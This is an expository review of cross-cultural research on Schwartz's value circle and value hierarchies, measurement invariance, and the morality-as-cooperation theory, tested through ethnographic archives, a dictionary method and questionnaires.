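| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours, both self-protection | −0.41 | Less negative |
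| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours, both person focus | 0.09 | Less positive or more negative |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours, both social focus | 0.08 | Less positive or more negative |

Opposite values correlated negatively in all 376 samples. Openness and self-transcendence are neighbours on the circle, as are conservation and self-enhancement, yet these pairs also correlated negatively in 375 samples. The other two neighbouring pairs varied most. Correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.60 between openness and self-enhancement, and from −0.45 to 0.55 between conservation and self-transcendence.

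National income predicted these differences as the model suggests. In richer countries, the correlations for all four neighbouring pairs were closer to zero, while those for the opposing pairs were unchanged. Income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between samples, compared with at most 13% for schooling and less than 9% for income inequality. The inequality figure is less certain because 44% of the samples had no inequality data.

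The negative correlations mean less than they seem to, because centring alone would give four scores with equal variance an average correlation of −0.33, and the six averages in the table have a mean of −0.32. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost every correlation turned positive, even between opposites. However, the rank order of the correlations stayed similar, and income still predicted how strongly neighbouring values correlated, so the sound finding is which pairs correlate more strongly than others.

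These differences affect what a score means. Rudnev and colleagues report in *Relations between values vary with economic development* that openness and self-enhancement correlate negatively in France, where people who care most about novelty and independence tend to care less about power and success. In Slovakia the correlation is strongly positive, so people who score high on openness also tend to be ambitious. Rudnev and colleagues think such differences may explain why self-transcendence predicts favourable attitudes to immigrants better in rich countries than in poor ones. In poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence usually score low on openness, and low openness may go with suspicion of newcomers. The two effects would then partly cancel out.

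### Why would wealth change the structure?

Rudnev and colleagues start from basic needs. The psychologist Abraham Maslow argued that people turn to higher needs, such as self-actualisation, once they have met their needs for food and safety. On this view, poverty would keep most people focused on self-protection, while prosperity would let some pursue growth. Schwartz's account of how values adapt to circumstances fits this. He argues that people usually come to value what they can attain, except for power and security, which matter more to people who can't attain them.

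The needs explanation accounts well for a change in priorities, but explaining a change in structure takes a further step. If nearly everyone in a country puts security first, people there differ little along the growth axis, which leaves little variation for correlations to pick up. Supporting this, Strack and Dobewall found that the more a sample's average respondent leaned towards growth, the more its members differed on the growth axis, with a correlation of 0.81. Once they controlled for the average position, the development index added almost nothing.

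On this reading, the conflict between growth and self-protection could be as real for a Ukrainian as for an Austrian but not show up in Ukrainian survey data. Other evidence, however, suggests that the difference also exists at the level of individuals. Rudnev and colleagues cite a study by Gollan and Witte that tested the circle within each person's own ratings. The circle fitted more than 70% of European respondents quite well, but it fitted less well in Southern and Eastern Europe.

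Rudnev and colleagues also propose that wealthier societies have more complex values, because people there have more goals within reach and can combine them in more ways. An earlier study by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt sorted Europeans into five groups by their value priorities. Four of the groups, with about 80% of the people, ranged from social to personal priorities. The fifth valued both openness and self-transcendence. People in richer countries were much more likely to belong to it, and it had no members in some of the less developed countries. So the second dimension may appear when a new combination of values becomes common. Strack and Dobewall cite a similar idea from the German sociologist Helmut Klages, who thought that some people in Western societies had fused formerly opposed values such as justice and self-direction.

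"Complexity" may only rename the finding, because Rudnev and colleagues identify complexity by the same weaker correlations it is meant to explain. Unexpectedly, among countries with similar incomes, those with more years of schooling had values closer to a single line. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that schools may teach pupils to sort values into social and selfish ones, or that the statistics cannot fully separate schooling from income.

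The schooling result also counts against the idea that the circle flattens in poorer countries because people there are less used to questionnaires. If that were the main cause, more schooling should make the structure rounder. Literacy probably does explain some of the worst SVS results, but the ellipse also appears in the simpler PVQ, including in representative European samples. Literacy may also have little to do with why students fit better than teachers. University students in poor countries often come from better-off families, so their circumstances may differ less from country to country. In Fontaine and colleagues' data, the link with development was indeed stronger among teachers.

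Response style is a more serious alternative explanation. The growth axis was weakest in the samples where agreement bias was strongest, with a correlation of −0.71 between axis strength and bias. But agreeing with everything raises all the correlations between values, so it can't bring conservation and self-transcendence closer while moving openness and self-transcendence apart, which is the change that turns the circle into a line. Agreement bias also left the social–person axis unaffected, although a general blurring of answers should weaken both axes.

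The items may still mean different things in different places. Strack and Dobewall mention the suggestion that people with few resources may see protecting nature as a matter of their own health, which would make it a self-protection value. Rudnev and colleagues reply that the same distortion is unlikely to appear in three separate questionnaires. But the three are closely related, because Schwartz wrote some PVQ items by paraphrasing the SVS, and the World Values Survey adapted its items from the PVQ. Research on Brazilian physicians that Rudnev and colleagues cite supports their argument more strongly, because it used a different instrument. It also found that a social–personal dimension was more stable than one resembling growth versus self-protection, and that the stability of both depended on people's living conditions.

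### Does the order survive?

Schwartz interprets these results as variation within a common structure. An ellipse spaces the values unevenly but keeps them in the predicted order. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience conflict between openness and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. He calls conflicts between specific values, such as tradition and hedonism, near-universal.

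Strack and Dobewall think the evidence refutes the claim that the circle is universal. The circle requires two conflicts, one between social and personal values and one between growth and self-protection, and they think only the first is universal.

Both sides accept nearly the same data, and much of their disagreement is about how far the circle can flatten into an ellipse before the order of values stops meaning anything. When two neighbouring values almost coincide, a survey can't show which comes first. In the averages from the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, self-enhancement correlated at −0.46 with conservation, its neighbour, and at −0.45 with self-transcendence, its opposite. The wave has only ten value items, and Rudnev and colleagues treat its results with caution. Still, the circle predicts a clear gap between those two figures. The data support Schwartz on the main conflicts,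 since no sample showed opposite values generally going together more than neighbouring ones. But the critics are right that the full circle describes some populations much better than others. Comparing a person or a chatbot with the standard circle therefore means using a pattern that is clearest in wealthy countries.

Little of the evidence comes from the poorest regions. Of the 318 tables that Steinmetz and colleagues analysed, eight came from sub-Saharan Africa and six from southern Asia, most of those from the Philippines and only one from India. Researchers have run very few tests of the circle in either region since 2020, and apparently none in small-scale societies of foragers, herders or subsistence farmers. Such tests matter because the Big Five personality traits reduced to two dimensions among the Tsimane.

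No one has shown that the circle fits a country better as that country grows richer. The findings on development come from comparing different countries, and the most recent data in Rudnev and colleagues' analysis date from 2014. Slovakia, Hungary and Romania have taken part in the European Social Survey repeatedly, so researchers could test the needs explanation by following them over time.

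## Do people everywhere rank the same values highest?

Schwartz's circle describes which values go together, but not which ones people care about most. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) examined whether people in different countries rank the values in the same order. They used SVS answers from adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 and about 19,000 students in 54, covering 63 nations in all. To remove national differences in how people use the scale, they shifted each sample's ratings to average 4.00. They also gave every nation equal weight.

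| Value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations | Singapore teachers | US students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 | 3.97 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 | 4.71 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 | 4.56 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 3.60 | 4.54 |
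| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 | 2.47 | 2.67 |

Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest in all three sets of samples, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. Schwartz and Bardi call this order the pan-cultural hierarchy. When they correlated each nation's ratings with the average for the other nations, the mean correlation was about 0.9 in all three sets, though single nations ranged from 0.57 to 0.98. When they gave equal weight to eight world regions instead of to nations, the order stayed the same for both teachers and students.

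The adult samples are less representative than they may seem. The Chinese sample consisted of Shanghai factory workers, and the only African one consisted of employed White South Africans, whose ratings matched the average more closely than any other group's. Black African teachers and students differed most from the other samples. They put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Among students in the six African nations, the average correlation with the worldwide order was 0.73, and in Uganda it was 0.57. But the African student samples correlated at 0.94 with one another, which suggests that they shared a different ranking rather than answering carelessly.

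Some of these samples, including those from Uganda and Nigeria, also had a poorly defined value structure. The samples from Zimbabwe and Ghana did not have this problem, so people can share the structure and still rank the values differently. Ghana is the weaker example because Ghanaian respondents' answers to the newer questionnaire did not match the growth and self-protection part of the circle.

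Populations can also share a ranking of values without sharing a structure. Slovak teachers' ratings correlated at 0.94 with the worldwide order, and French teachers' at only 0.74. Yet Strack and Dobewall found that in Slovakia in 2008 the circle had nearly collapsed into a line. The samples differ in date and occupation, so this is only an illustration, but the two findings don't conflict. The ranking depends on how much a population cares about each value on average, while the structure depends on whether people who care more about one value also tend to care more about another.

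### Why would this order arise?

Schwartz and Bardi explain the ranking by what societies need from their members. Cooperative relations within families and other close groups matter most. People must also be willing to work, solve problems and come up with new ideas. They must be able to satisfy some of their own desires too, or they will withdraw their effort from the group.

Benevolence ranks highest on this account because it supports cooperation among people who depend on each other every day. Self-direction encourages new ideas and satisfies the individual, usually without harming anyone else. Universalism matters once people have to deal with outsiders, at school or at work. Conformity and security prevent conflict, but they rank in the middle because they frustrate people's desires and discourage new solutions. Achievement also ranks in the middle because it motivates useful work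 but can disrupt relationships. Parents have little reason to teach their children hedonism or stimulation, which mainly serve the individual. Power comes last because pursuing it often means harming or exploiting others.

Schwartz and Bardi call this explanation tentative. They already knew the ranking when they wrote it, and similar reasoning could justify a different order. For example, they say tradition ranks low because it concerns abstract symbols and rarely affects the people one deals with daily. But they also grant that tradition can strengthen a group's solidarity, which would be a good explanation for a high rank.

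The explanation for the African samples is easier to test. Households in these countries averaged more than ten people and often included several generations and the children of different mothers. Schwartz and Bardi argue that so many people can live closely together only if they follow rules and obey authority, and that children without privacy have less chance to develop an independent self. If so, the ranking of values should change as households shrink. The pan-cultural hierarchy would then depend on living conditions that most nations now share, and it may have been less common when more people lived in large households.

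### How two averages can hide the people behind them

The hierarchy describes national averages, and a high correlation between two countries' averages is weak evidence that their people are alike. Suppose two countries, Cassia and Delmar, contain only novelty-seekers and settled people. Novelty-seekers make up 60% of Cassia and 40% of Delmar.

| Value | Novelty-seekers | Settled people | Cassia average | Delmar average |
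|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Self-direction | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Universalism | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Security | 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Hedonism | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Achievement | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Conformity | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Stimulation | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Tradition | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Power | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The two national averages correlate at 0.86, nearly as strongly as a typical real country's average does with the worldwide order. But the ratings of a novelty-seeker and a settled person correlate at −0.30. Benevolence comes first in both averages, although nobody in either country ranks it first, because novelty-seekers prefer self-direction and settled people prefer security. For each value on which the two kinds of people differ, 96% of the variance is between people in the same country and only 4% is between the countries.

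As in the example, real data vary more within countries than between them. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combined SVS answers from 67 countries, PVQ answers from 19 and World Values Survey answers from 62. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries in all three datasets, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that is shared within cultures and differs between them. It also ranked first in Black African samples.

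Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, the internet and formal schooling have made countries more alike and people within each country more different. She believes that Fischer and Schwartz would not have got the same result decades earlier. Testing this would require comparable surveys from before 1988, when the earliest of Schwartz and Bardi's samples answered the SVS.

### Groups that cross borders

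The example of Cassia and Delmar assumes two kinds of people. *Within-and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2016) uses latent class analysis to find such groups in real data. The method assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and estimates the groups' sizes and answer patterns from the data. The five resulting groups, from 29 countries, are the same ones that suggested more complex values in richer countries. They differ in how many members recognise themselves in each description. The table gives three examples from *Schwartz values in Europe* (2014), a presentation of the same work based on 55,532 respondents.

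| Group | Share of Europeans | Loyal to friends | Follows rules | Wants to be rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 17% | 88% | 16% | 3% |
| Strong social focus | 17% | 92% | 65% | 15% |
| Weak social focus | 26% | 85% | 58% | 8% |
| Weak personal focus | 22% | 61% | 35% | 23% |
| Strong personal focus | 18% | 73% | 30% | 49% |

Loyalty to friends came first or second among the 21 descriptions in every group. So averaging alone does not explain the importance of benevolence, the way it does in Cassia and Delmar. The groups agree much less about rules and wealth.

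Most of the 29 countries had members of all five groups, but in very different proportions. For respondents with average characteristics, such as age and education, the estimated chance of belonging to the growth group was 52% in Switzerland and 47% in Sweden, but 0% in Slovakia, Russia and Turkey. The number of groups is partly a matter of choice. One statistical test found no significant gain from adding a sixth group, but other measures of fit kept improving as groups were added. An earlier analysis of 33 countries by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), also titled *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, used six.

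Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, measured how similar two groups are by how much their answers overlap. They compared groups defined by nationality, age, gender, education and other characteristics on 22 variables, including values. Most of the groups overlapped heavily, but countries were less alike than groups of any other kind. *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, a summary on the site Science Trends, gives an example in which about 86% of British participants' answers had a match among Polish participants' answers. If two groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, the curves share an area of 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. An overlap of 86% would then mean that the averages differ by about 0.35 standard deviations.

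Comparing two populations one value at a time can make them look more alike than they are. Two countries that differed by 0.35 standard deviations on each of nine unrelated measures would overlap by 86% on each measure, but by only about 60% on all nine together. The real figure would be different because values are related to one another, but the same effect helps explain why countries that differ modestly on single values can have very different shares of people in the growth group.

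Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, want researchers to stop describing a culture by its average member. They argue that psychologists check that a scale's items correlate before adding them up, but nobody checks that the people in a country have similar profiles before averaging them. Their method compares each person's ratings with ten ideal rankings derived from the circle. The ideal ranking for stimulation, for example, puts stimulation first, hedonism and self-direction next, and security, conformity and tradition last. Each person is assigned to the type they match best, if the correlation is at least 0.50, and the country is described by its distribution of types. This avoids the problem in Cassia and Delmar. But the ideal rankings assume the circle, so the method may work less well in countries where the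 circle is flattened.

### Can researchers compare the averages at all?

Comparing countries' average scores also requires scalar invariance, which Schwartz's questionnaires have rarely shown. The 49-group study by Schwartz and Cieciuch did not find it either. In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the 21-item questionnaire using responses from 39,596 people in 20 countries in the first round of the European Social Survey. They found metric invariance across the 20 countries, but scalar invariance only within subsets of them.

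Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, used data from the survey's second round and found that even configural invariance failed across 25 countries. Metric invariance held for 14 of them, with seven values instead of ten. Scalar invariance did hold between the two rounds within each of 19 countries, though Davidov had to adjust the model for ten of them. The survey is therefore more reliable for tracking changes in one country's average than for comparing averages between countries.

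These failures undermine some parts of the pan-cultural hierarchy more than others. Among adults, benevolence scores 2.37 points higher than power, and only a very large error in the items could reverse that. Self-direction, universalism and security are within 0.04 points of each other, so a small translation error could put them in any order.

A ranking also depends on how strongly the items are worded. Few people admit to wanting a lot of money and expensive things, and power might have ranked higher with a milder item. Even two items for the same value, such as benevolence, can get very different responses. In the group with a strong personal focus, 73% saw themselves as loyal to friends but only 53% as eager to help the people around them. Schwartz and Bardi tested how much the choice of items matters by splitting the SVS items for each value at random into two halves, twenty times.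 Scores from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average after correction for their shorter length, and most values moved by no more than one place. This suggests that the choice of items from Schwartz's list matters little, but it can't show whether the list as a whole makes power sound worse than it needs to.

Welzel and colleagues reject the demand for invariance altogether, but other researchers keep it in a looser form. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014) describe two ways to do this in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*. One is partial invariance, which allows some items to behave differently as long as enough of the others match. A common rule for questionnaire scales requires at least two items with equal intercepts. In the example of Arvia and Belland, the researchers could let the mistranslated item differ and compare the countries on the other two, which would correctly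 show that people in both care equally about tradition. But the 21-item questionnaire has only two items for every value except universalism. If the two give different results, the data can't show which one is causing the problem, and dropping either leaves only one. Merging neighbouring values provides more items but makes the list of values coarser.

Approximate invariance instead lets every intercept differ slightly between countries. The researcher decides in advance how much difference to expect. If the differences are assumed to have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, for instance, about 95% of them should be smaller than 0.2 points. This is more realistic than requiring exact equality, but the result depends partly on the variance the researcher chose.

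How much error is acceptable depends on the claim. Errors of 0.2 points would not threaten the finding that people in most countries rate benevolence far above power, but they could easily change whether security or self-direction comes second in a particular country. Close rankings like that need either a much stricter test or a second questionnaire that gives the same order.

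## Are the seven cooperative morals found in every society?

Schwartz's questionnaires have hardly reached small-scale societies. Supporters of morality-as-cooperation have instead worked mostly from anthropologists' descriptions of the peoples they lived among. These descriptions cover many small and remote societies, so they are better than surveys for finding out how widespread a moral is. They are much less useful for working out how morals relate to one another or how people rank them.

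### Morals as solutions to games

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which the outcome for each side depends on what the other side does. In a zero-sum game, one side can gain only what the other loses. Curry's theory is about other games, in which both sides can gain, or at least avoid harm. Curry argues that evolution and culture have both produced solutions to these games, in the form of instincts, customs, rules and institutions.

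*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) describes seven problems and the moral that each should produce. The examples of good and bad conduct below come mostly from *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019), which introduced a questionnaire based on the theory.

| Moral | Problem | Good conduct | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Relatives share genes, so helping them can pay | Caring for relatives | Neglect, incest |
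| Group | People gain by acting together but must know what others will do | Loyalty, following local customs | Betrayal |
| Reciprocity | Each side is tempted to take a favour and not return it | Returning favours, gratitude, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Bravery | Rivals need to know who is stronger without fighting | Courage, fortitude, generosity | Cowardice, miserliness |
| Deference | Someone has to give way | Respect, obedience, humility | Disrespect, arrogance |
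| Fairness | Two sides want something they could divide | Compromise, equal shares | Favouritism |
| Property | Two sides want something one of them already has | Leaving it with its holder | Theft, trespass |

A full brother has a 50% chance of carrying a copy of any particular gene. A gene for helping brothers can therefore spread if the help reduces the helper's own reproduction by less than half of what it adds to the brother's. The theory treats bravery and deference as parts of the same solution to conflict between rivals. When rivals can see who is stronger, the weaker one gives way and neither gets hurt.

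The property problem can be illustrated with what biologists call the hawk-dove game. Two people want the same thing, which is worth 2 to either of them, and each can fight or yield. If only one fights, that person takes it. If both yield, they share it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning it or suffering an injury worth −4, so each person's expected payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

| Your payoff | The other person fights | The other person yields |
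|---|---|---|
| You fight | −1 | 2 |
| You yield | 0 | 1 |

Neither always fighting nor always yielding can last as a general habit. If everyone yields, a fighter gets 2 instead of 1, and if everyone fights, someone who yields gets 0 instead of −1. The population settles at half fighting and half yielding, where each choice brings an average of 0.5.

Now suppose one of the two people had the thing first, and everyone follows the rule "owner fights, intruder yields". An owner who expects the intruder to yield gets 2 by fighting and 1 by yielding. An intruder who expects the owner to fight gets −1 by fighting and 0 by yielding. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it is stable. People who are owners half the time then average 1, twice what they got without the rule, because nobody gets injured. Someone who always fought would average 0.5 against people who follow the rule.

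The rule holds only if an injury does more harm than the prize does good. If an injury took only 1 off a player's score, an intruder who fought would average 0.5 instead of 0, and players would stop respecting possession. The opposite rule, "intruder fights, owner yields", is just as stable in this game, because both sides still know who should yield. The game therefore can't explain why people settled on possession. One possible explanation is that owners usually value what they have more than intruders do, or can defend it more easily.

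The game also doesn't explain why people call theft wrong rather than merely unwise. In a comment published with the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that most people like ice cream without thinking it a virtue, and that rats and dogs cooperate without a sense of right and wrong. Curry and his co-authors replied that what promotes cooperation is an objective matter, and that people who want to cooperate need a shared standard to appeal to. This may explain why it is useful to treat morals as more than personal tastes, but it does not show how humans came to do so.

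### What anthropologists recorded in 60 societies

The theory implies that people everywhere approve of the seven kinds of behaviour. To test this, Curry and colleagues used the standard list of 60 societies, a random sample from six regions of the world. To qualify, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

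They took their passages from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies in which anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by subject. They collected every paragraph indexed under "Ethics" or "Norms" for these societies, then searched the rest of the archive with other headings and keywords. This gave 3,460 paragraphs, about 607,000 words, from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

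Curry and Mullins each read all the paragraphs and recorded whether the text presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They set aside those they thought irrelevant. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the remaining 1,426 paragraphs, and the three then resolved all their disagreements by discussion. They found evidence about at least one of the seven morals in 761 paragraphs, for a total of 962 observations.

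In 961 of the 962 observations, people approved of the cooperative behaviour. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

The next table gives the results for each moral. Kappa measures how closely the independent coder agreed with the first two before discussion. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

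| Moral | Societies with approval on record, of 60 | Approving observations | Kappa | Share of societies that could still disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 54 | 218 | 0.75 | 5% |
| Family | 47 | 214 | 0.52 | 6% |
| Group | 44 | 127 | 0.47 | 7% |
| Reciprocity | 43 | 151 | 0.66 | 7% |
| Deference | 35 | 133 | 0.56 | 8% |
| Bravery | 32 | 101 | 0.65 | 9% |
| Fairness | 9 | 17 | 0.14 | 28% |

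The results largely support the claim that no society on record condemns any of the seven, but not the claim that every society has all seven. The average society showed 4.4 of them. Only the Libyan Bedouin and the Hokkien of Taiwan showed all seven, and the records for the Somali and the Khasi contained just one each. Summaries often merge the two claims. *Grand challenges in social physics* (2018), for example, describes the study as finding that seven moral rules are universal.

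The last column of the table shows how common disapproval of each behaviour could be even though the study found no counter-examples. If a share p of all societies disapproved of a behaviour, the chance that n randomly chosen societies would include none that disapprove is (1 − p)ⁿ. The column gives the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, where n is the number of societies with any evidence on that moral. For property, the data make it unlikely that more than about one society in twenty disapproves. For fairness, with evidence from nine societies, more than a quarter could disapprove without the study finding one. The calculation assumes that ethnographers were as likely to write down disapproval as approval, which nobody has checked.

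Curry and colleagues think most of the gaps come from incomplete records. The ethnographers were not trying to test this theory, and the team found more of the seven morals in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive. The correlation was 0.43, so the amount of text accounts for about 18% of the variation in how many morals were found, which leaves room for other causes.

The category definitions also affected the counts. People can help their families in many ways, but the team counted fairness only when people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The independent coder also counted general praise for sharing, which explains the very low kappa. The original two coders excluded those cases because they usually could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all. The count of nine societies therefore reflects the narrow definition more than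 the rarity of fairness.

For other morals the test was lenient. The instructions told coders to count any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. But an ethnographer may use "property rights" to describe who owns which field, without reporting that anyone thinks theft is wrong. Because these English phrases imply approval, some of the apparent agreement between societies may reflect views shared by the ethnographers, which could inflate the counts for property and family in particular. The first two coders' filter is a smaller concern. The third coder could not have caught a disapproving passage that both of them had discarded, but the coders never disagreed about whether a passage was positive or negative, only about whether to count it.

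### A dictionary for 256 societies

In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry replaced the coders with a word count because reading by hand takes a long time. They listed words and phrases for upholding or violating each moral, asked colleagues for more, and expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. They then removed the many false matches by hand. The list for upholding reciprocity includes "iou" and "give-and-take", and the one for violating fairness includes "cronyism". The bravery list also covers generosity, which the earlier study had left out.

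They applied the dictionary to every paragraph indexed under "Ethics" in the archive, about 1.6 million words on 256 societies, including the original 60. A paragraph's score for a moral is the percentage of its words that appear in that moral's list. To estimate how many societies had each moral, they used the hand-coded paragraphs to work out which scores should count as a sign of it.

| Moral | Hand coding, 60 societies | Dictionary, same 60 | Dictionary, other 196 |
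|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Except for property, the dictionary finds the morals far more often than the human readers did. Alfano and colleagues reason that it overestimates by about the same amount in the original 60 societies and the other 196, since the paragraph scores of the two sets barely differ. They conclude that the true figures are about the same in both. But the dictionary's estimates are lower in the new societies for every moral, by 7 to 19 percentage points. Some of the shortfall may come from thinner descriptions, since these societies did not have to meet the requirements for the sample of 60. Either way, the results do not show that the morals are equally common in both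 sets.

The validation was also weaker than it sounds. The dictionary's predictions matched the hand coding about 80% of the time, but always answering "no" would have matched more often, because most paragraphs don't contain any given moral. For example, only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs that Alfano and colleagues used for the comparison concerned family values, so always answering "no" would have been right 94% of the time. The dictionary found 110 of the 138 but wrongly flagged another 469, so fewer than one in five of its positive results were correct. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

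The dictionary still has some validity, because each word list predicted its own moral better than the other six lists did. This makes it better suited to comparing large groups of texts than to deciding whether a particular society has a moral. It also doesn't distinguish praise from condemnation. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score, so the second study provides no new test of whether any society condemns the seven behaviours.

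Differences between regions and ways of making a living were statistically significant but small. Region accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in scores between paragraphs, and way of making a living for about 2%. These figures may understate how much societies differ. For any given word list, at least half the paragraphs contain none of its words. Scores therefore vary widely between paragraphs, which makes any regional difference look small.

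The averages differ quite a lot between groups of societies. Words about bravery made up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% of the text on North American ones. Words about family were about twice as common in text on intensive farmers as in text on hunter-gatherers. Words about property were about a quarter as common in text on societies with commercial economies as in text on the others, which would be odd if the counts measured how much people care about ownership. Perhaps ethnographers of commercial societies saw less need to mention property, or filed it under law.

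Alfano and colleagues also read some of the passages that the dictionary had flagged and found more awkward cases than the first study had. An ethnographer of the !Kung San of southern Africa reported that they do not value fighting, that they have no ideal of brave masculinity, and that their heroes are healers. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo have no moral duty to return gifts or help, though another wrote that they expect people to repay every debt. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, Greek shepherds admired thieves who got away with it, and Pashtun families in Pakistan encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other.

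Alfano and colleagues see these cases as conflicts between the seven morals, with courage outweighing property. This is plausible for the thefts, since the accounts praise the thief's nerve, and the Greek one adds that the act was still illegal. It fits the !Kung less well, because they don't prize bravery in battle, and the passage describes nothing that outweighs it. Since a few spot checks turned up these cases, it would be worth systematically searching the records of all 256 societies by hand before repeating the claim that there are no counter-examples.

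### The questionnaire

The archive can show whether a moral was present, but not how strongly individuals hold it. Curry and colleagues designed the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire to measure that. Its 42 items are split between two scales, each with three items per moral. On the Relevance scale, people rate how much a consideration, such as whether someone kept what didn't belong to them, matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong. On the Judgement scale, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "You should always put the interests of your family first".

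A sample of 1,392 British adults rated all seven morals as at least somewhat relevant, from 54 out of 100 for deference to 67 for family. Factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people answer in similar ways, found the seven expected groups on both the Relevance and Judgement scales. This is partly because the team had used the same people's answers to choose the items, keeping those of the original 154 that fit best with other items on the same moral. In a fairer test with 469 Americans, the Relevance items again formed seven groups, but the Judgement items formed five.

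The two scales also do not always measure the same thing. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the other for most morals, but not for fairness or property. Researchers in Turkey translated the questionnaire for its first independent test, and their paper, *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey*, notes that only the Relevance scale had fitted the original data well.

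In *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues also gave the questionnaire, along with political questions, to 518 people in the United States, 552 in Denmark, 353 in the Netherlands and 1,337 in an international online sample. In all four samples, more conservative people put more weight on deference. This suggests that the deference items work in similar ways in each sample, but it is not a test of measurement invariance. Like many samples in research on values, these came from rich countries or the internet.

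Even a questionnaire that fitted well everywhere would measure only general ideals. According to *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, ideals like those measured by this questionnaire and the moral foundations questionnaires poorly predict everyday behavior.

### Morals that the list leaves out

Both ethnographic studies looked only for the seven morals, so they could not show that morality contains nothing else. In the 60-society study, 2,699 of the 3,460 paragraphs contained no evidence about any of the seven, and nobody systematically sorted those paragraphs by topic. Curry and colleagues mention morals they came across but did not code, including hard work, honesty, chastity, hospitality, some forms of purity, and what gods and ancestors expect of people.

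Harm is the most obvious omission from the seven. Bloom doubts that any community would let a person punch someone in the face unprovoked and have nothing to answer for, and he notes that even babies respond to such acts. The reply is that harm is not a moral category of its own. People condemn assault because it is uncooperative, but they approve of punishment and self-defence, which help cooperation, and they treat some harm in competition as neutral. This explains why people judge the same blow differently in different settings. But it leaves unclear how a coder should classify an unprovoked attack on a stranger, which betrays no group, breaks no exchange and takes no property.

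The list generally covers duties to outsiders poorly. The coding instructions for property defined the wrong as stealing "from your group at least", so cattle raids on enemies would not count against it. Duties to strangers do seem to vary. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke used the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that stories in societies with more trade and money gave more weight to trust and to morals that apply to everyone. That fits the idea that people moralise the kinds of cooperation they need, but it also suggests that the seven leave out one of the most important morals in modern life.

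Purity is the omission that other reviewers mention most. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust, which moral foundations theory covers. Curry and colleagues argue that people moralise disgust only when it affects others, so avoiding rotten fruit is not a moral matter but coughing over someone is. This is harder to maintain given their own British data, in which respondents rated the relevance of purity at an average of 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 6, about the same as loyalty at 3.77. The team accepts that it still has to explain this.

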